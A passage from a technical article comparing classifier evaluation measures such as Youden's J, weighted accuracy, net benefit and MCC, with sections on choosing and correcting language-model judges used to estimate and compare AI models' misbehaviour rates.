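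Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, derive the same condition for accuracy on an artificially balanced data set, which ranks classifiers as J does. Their alternative is weighted accuracy, which counts each positive case m times:

weighted accuracy = (m·TP + TN) / (m·P + N),

where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. It equals 1 minus the classifier's cost as a share of the cost of getting every case wrong. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss costs nine false alarms. A classifier that finds 15 of the positives and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.80 for labelling everything negative. Its weighted accuracy is 0.71, compared with 0.31. J is also higher for this classifier, but it would be higher even if both errors cost the same, when labelling everything negative would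 be cheaper.

Lombardo and colleagues then compared many measures with total cost in simulated customer-retention and credit-scoring problems, where the cost of an error varied between customers. J, kappa and MCC followed cost well only when m was near (1 − π)/π. Weighted accuracy followed it well in almost all cases, but less well when 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than about 60% of the revenue. But the researchers assigned the predicted labels at random, so every "classifier" was guessing, and the correlations give little evidence of how misleading J would be for comparing real classifiers. The algebraic result does not depend on the simulations.

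Finding m is harder than using it. For bankruptcy prediction, Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate of about 35 and another of 10 to 50. If nobody can name a figure, they suggest asking which of several imaginary classifiers would be worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are sick, and a clinic's director makes two judgements:

- Flagging no one is worse than finding all the sick and flagging 60% of the healthy. Then 50 misses are worse than 570 false alarms, so m is above 11.4.
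- Flagging everyone is worse than getting 60% of each group wrong. Then 950 false alarms are worse than 30 misses and 570 false alarms, so m is below 12.7.

The choice of 60% partly explains the narrow range. With 50%, the same two judgements would put m anywhere between 9.5 and 19.

### Net benefit

A doctor may find it easier to say how high a patient's risk must be before treatment is worthwhile. Call this risk t. For a patient whose risk is exactly t, treating and not treating are equally good, so t times the gain from treating a sick person equals 1 − t times the harm from treating a healthy one. One false alarm therefore does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as one true positive does good. Net benefit is the good minus the harm, per person tested:

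net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·t/(1 − t).

When m = (1 − t)/t, net benefit equals π − (expected cost)/m, so the classifier with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected cost. A doctor who would treat a patient with a 10% risk of disease is willing to treat nine healthy people for each sick one.

Here is the screening test (TPR 0.80, FPR 0.10, prevalence 0.10) for three doctors with different values of t:

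| Risk at which the doctor would treat, t | m | Screening test | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.070 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.010 | −0.800 | 0 |

J is 0.70 for all three doctors. For the second, using the test is worth as much as finding 70 sick people per 1,000 with no false alarms. The first would do better to treat everyone, and the third to treat no one.

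The test is worth using only if the treatment threshold t is between 0.024 and 0.471, the disease rates among the people it clears and the people it flags. A doctor who would treat at a risk of 2% would still treat someone with a negative result, and one who would treat only above 50% would not treat someone with a positive result, so the test would not change either decision. The width of this range, 0.446, is the test's Markedness. If t equals the prevalence π, net benefit is π·J, so J ranks tests correctly for a doctor who would treat anyone with an above-average risk.

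Doctors disagree about t, so researchers often plot net benefit against it. This plot, called a decision curve, also includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. If one test's curve is highest at all reasonable values of t, doctors don't have to agree on a single value.

### Alarms, misses and plain error counts

Someone who must act on an alarm needs to know the precision at the prevalence where the classifier is used, not at the test set's prevalence. If misses are the main danger, recall is the right measure, but only together with a limit on false alarms, which may be a rate or a number of appointments. Suppose a clinic uses the scoring classifier on the 2,000 test cases and can follow up 300 of them. The three lowest thresholds flag too many people (538, 423 and 354). Of the other two, 0.50 has the higher recall (0.82 compared with 0.78) and flags 272. It is therefore the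 best of the five thresholds for a clinic with this fixed number of appointments, although it never gives the lowest weighted total of errors when each type of error has a fixed weight.

Accuracy is the right measure when m is 1 and the test set has the same class mix as the population the classifier will be used on, because the expected cost is then 1 − accuracy. The accuracy of always predicting the larger class is the baseline to report beside it.

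### Two raters of equal standing

If neither set of labels counts as the truth, the measure should treat both sets alike, as kappa and MCC do, and Vach's defence of kappa applies. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses kappa to find out whether language models grade answers as people do. It counts a model as human-like if the model's average kappa is less than one standard deviation from the human average of 0.801. The models that passed had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816.

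This comparison is fair as long as everyone grades the same answers, because a difference in class mix then can't explain a difference in kappa. A model could still pass by making the same mistakes as the human graders.

### MCC or Informedness?

People also recommend MCC for judging a classifier against the truth, where it competes with J. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend it as the default. Their main argument is that a high MCC guarantees four high rates: TPR, specificity (1 − FPR), precision, and the share of negative labels that are correct. A high J guarantees only three of them. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, make the same argument against the area under the ROC curve, which does not measure precision.

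The guarantee follows from MCC² = J·M. Neither J nor M can exceed 1, so for a better-than-chance classifier each is at least MCC². TPR and specificity are never below J, and precision and negative predictive value are never below M, so all four rates are at least MCC². An MCC of 0.9 guarantees that each rate is at least 0.81, which is useful, but an MCC of 0.5 guarantees only 0.25.

Chicco and colleagues support their case with tables in which one class is extremely rare. Two of them are:

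| TP / FN / FP / TN | Rarer class | Share of it labelled correctly | Correct labels among those naming it | J | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 1 / 5,000 / 94,900 | Positive | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.94 | 0.136 |
| 90,000 / 10,000 / 1 / 9 | Negative | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.027 |

They describe the first classifier as well informed, as J indicates, and note that a positive result makes the disease 19 times as likely. They call J "clearly misleading" for the second table because almost all the negative labels are wrong. But they also remark that the two tables would look similar if the class names in one were swapped. Each classifier recognises most members of a very rare class, but most of its labels naming that class are wrong because the class is so rare. In the second table, a negative label still makes a case nine times as likely to be negative. J is therefore as fair a description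 of the second classifier as of the first. A better objection to the second J is that it depends on only ten negative cases.

The argument against MCC is that it changes with prevalence. For the screening test's rates, Baygin and colleagues find that MCC falls from 0.704 to 0.074 as prevalence falls from 0.5 to 0.001. Chicco and colleagues show how this can mislead with two published classifiers. One labels 70% of each class correctly and has an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data. The other labels 80% of each class correctly but has an MCC of only 0.3, because its data set is 5% positive. It would have the higher MCC if both classifiers used the same data. Chicco and colleagues therefore recommend J for comparisons across data sets. They also recommend it for measuring how far a classifier is from random guessing.

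Their example with real data does not settle the matter. They trained four classifiers to recognise colon cancer from the gene activity of 62 people. The decision tree had the highest average MCC (0.447), while the naive Bayes classifier had the highest average J (0.444, against 0.429 for the tree). Each test set had only about 12 people, and the averages come from ten repetitions on the same 62 people, so differences this small are weak evidence for either ranking.

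Chicco and colleagues themselves recommend MCC more narrowly, for studies in which both classes matter equally and correct predictions matter as much as recognising the actual cases. The class mix must also be the one the user cares about. Even then, ranking by MCC is not equivalent to ranking by weighted errors, whatever fixed weight a miss is given, because MCC is not a weighted sum of the four counts.

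### Choosing a judge to compare AI models

Researchers who compare how often AI models misbehave usually have another language model judge the responses. They only count the flagged responses and don't act on any single label. The measured rate is FPR + J × true rate, so the measured gap between two models is J times the true gap. Collot and colleagues conclude that the judge with the highest J is best, so they preferred judge A to judge B. They report balanced accuracy because its scale is more familiar.

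They tested this in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five models with true rates between 1% and 50%. The best judge put the most pairs of models in the right order. The researchers then chose a judge by its score on a separate set of labelled examples, using four measures. One was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in the share of pairs ordered correctly |
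|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

It isn't clear which sample sizes produced these figures. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each.

A more serious problem is that the simulation drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half the judges were worse than guessing. Such a judge has a negative J and tends to rank the models backwards, but its accuracy can still be high. At a prevalence of 0.10, for example, a judge with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.10 has an accuracy of 0.815. Part of balanced accuracy's lead therefore comes from avoiding judges that nobody should use, and the simulation doesn't show how large the lead would be among competent judges.

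The argument from the measured gap also leaves out noise. A larger gap is easier to detect only if the random variation in the two measured rates does not grow as fast. Judges C and D, from Collot and colleagues' second comparison, show the difference. Suppose they judge two models whose true rates are 10% and 20%:

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| FPR | 0.025 | 0 |
| J | 0.225 | 0.200 |
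| Measured rates | 4.75% and 7% | 2% and 4% |
| Measured gap, in percentage points | 2.25 | 2 |
| Gap divided by the noise from one response per model | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Responses per model for a gap of two standard errors | about 870 | 580 |

The noise is √[β₁(1 − β₁) + β₂(1 − β₂)], where β₁ and β₂ are the two measured rates. Judge D has the lower J, but researchers need a third fewer responses with it. Judge C's false alarms make its measured rates more variable without widening the gap between them.

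When models have similar true rates of misbehaviour, the judge with the highest MCC at that rate needs the fewest responses to detect a small difference between them. This is because the square of the ratio between gap and noise is proportional to J²/[β(1 − β)], and multiplying this by π(1 − π), which is the same for every judge, gives MCC². MCC is 0.408 for judge D and 0.353 for judge C.

By the same calculation, judge A needs fewer responses than judge B when the true rates are 10% and 20%, but slightly more when they are 1% and 2%. MCC's dependence on prevalence is an advantage for this purpose, because the noise also depends on prevalence. Collot and colleagues did not include MCC in their simulation.

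### Correcting the judge's errors

The Rogan–Gladen correction removes a judge's distortion by subtracting the judge's FPR from the measured rate and dividing the result by J. Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval and a way of allocating the human-labelled examples that narrows it. Dividing by a small J magnifies the noise, so a poor judge is still less useful than a good one after the correction.

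When the measured rate is close to FPR, a small change in FPR can greatly change the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that decides whether pairs of items from different reviewers are similar. On labelled pairs, the classifier had a TPR of 61/70 and an FPR of 3/94. If it flagged 5% of new pairs, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. With one more false alarm among the 94, the corrected rate would be 0.9%.

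*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where the correction fails completely. A judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the measured rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's TPR, so only the human review could reveal the defects.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this correction with a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the responses, and the judge labels both that sample and many more. In one version, PPI++, the estimated rate is

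human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate in the sample).

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, so researchers can choose the value that gives the lowest variance. The basic method sets λ to 1 and averages the judge's labels over the other responses only. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples even this method has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and they find the same in simulations.

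Their formulas also show that when there are very many other responses, the best λ is the judge's Markedness, and the variance is 1 − MCC² times what it would be with the human labels alone. Judge A has an MCC of 0.427, so it would reduce the variance by only 18%, and 1,000 human labels with its help would give the same variance as about 1,220 without it. A judge with an MCC of 0.9 would reduce the variance by 81%. Collot and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that such methods need a high correlation between the judge's labels and the truth.

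### When the judge treats models differently

All comparisons based on a single J assume that the judge has the same TPR and FPR for every model. Collot and colleagues name this as a limitation, since a judge may favour responses from models related to it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees with them about using J to choose judges but shows that the assumption can fail badly.

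Fiedler compared the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, decided whether each answer was correct. On biology questions its J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma was really ahead by 4.8 percentage points:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
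| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same TPR and FPR for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate TPR and FPR | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected labels rank the wrong model first. Using one TPR and one FPR for both models enlarges this error, because it divides a gap that already has the wrong sign by a J of about 0.38. Using a separate TPR and FPR for each model removes the false confidence, but with a J as low as 0.09, the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranks the right model first but overstates its lead.

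A correction with shared rates can be wrong even when the judge's J is similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR, specificity and J for each model, the difference in J, and intervals for all of them. Authors should also say whether the human labels used for a correction cover one model's answers or both, and should weaken their claims when J is low or differs between models.

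### Picking the best of several answers

Neither J nor MCC over all responses is enough to evaluate a judge used to choose the best of several answers to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing by its scores achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

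Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of pairs. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. J calculated over all responses would have the same weakness as the overall correlation, because a judge can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones without being able to identify the better answer to each.

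### Matching measures to questions

Published guides also tie the choice of measure to the purpose. Baygin and colleagues describe this approach as in line with *Metrics Reloaded*, a framework for image analysis. They suggest recall at a threshold fixed in advance for screening, precision at the target prevalence for confirming a diagnosis, and kappa for agreement between raters. For "balanced overall decisions" with unequal classes, they suggest either MCC or balanced accuracy, although the two can rank classifiers differently. They add that each application still needs its own analysis of costs or utility.

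Authors following their checklist report the number of cases in each class, which class is positive, how they chose the threshold, and how they calculated any interval. They also provide the four counts or a file of predictions. The counts are the most valuable item because readers can use them to calculate whichever label-based measure suits their question, at their own prevalence.

| Question | Measure | Report beside it |
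|---|---|---|
| How well do the labels separate the classes, whatever the class mix? | J, or balanced accuracy | TPR, FPR, the number of cases in each class, an interval |
| How well do the scores separate the classes at all thresholds? | Area under the ROC curve | TPR and FPR at the threshold in use |
| Which classifier or threshold does the least harm? | Expected cost or net benefit | The price of a miss, the prevalence in use, the results of flagging everyone and no one |
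| How likely is an alarm to be right? | Precision at the prevalence in use | That prevalence, recall |
| Does the classifier miss few enough positives? | Recall, with a limit on false alarms | FPR, the number of cases flagged |
| How many errors will there be, if all are equally bad? | Accuracy on a representative sample | The accuracy of always naming the larger class |
| Do two raters of equal standing agree? | Kappa or MCC | Agreement on each class, how often each rater uses each label |
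| Which judge best detects a small difference between AI models? | MCC at the models' own rates | TPR and FPR for each model separately |
| How often does a model really misbehave? | A rate corrected with human labels | The method, the number of human labels, the judge's J, an interval |
| Which answer to a prompt is best? | Share of the possible improvement achieved | Correlation within prompts, how often scores tie |
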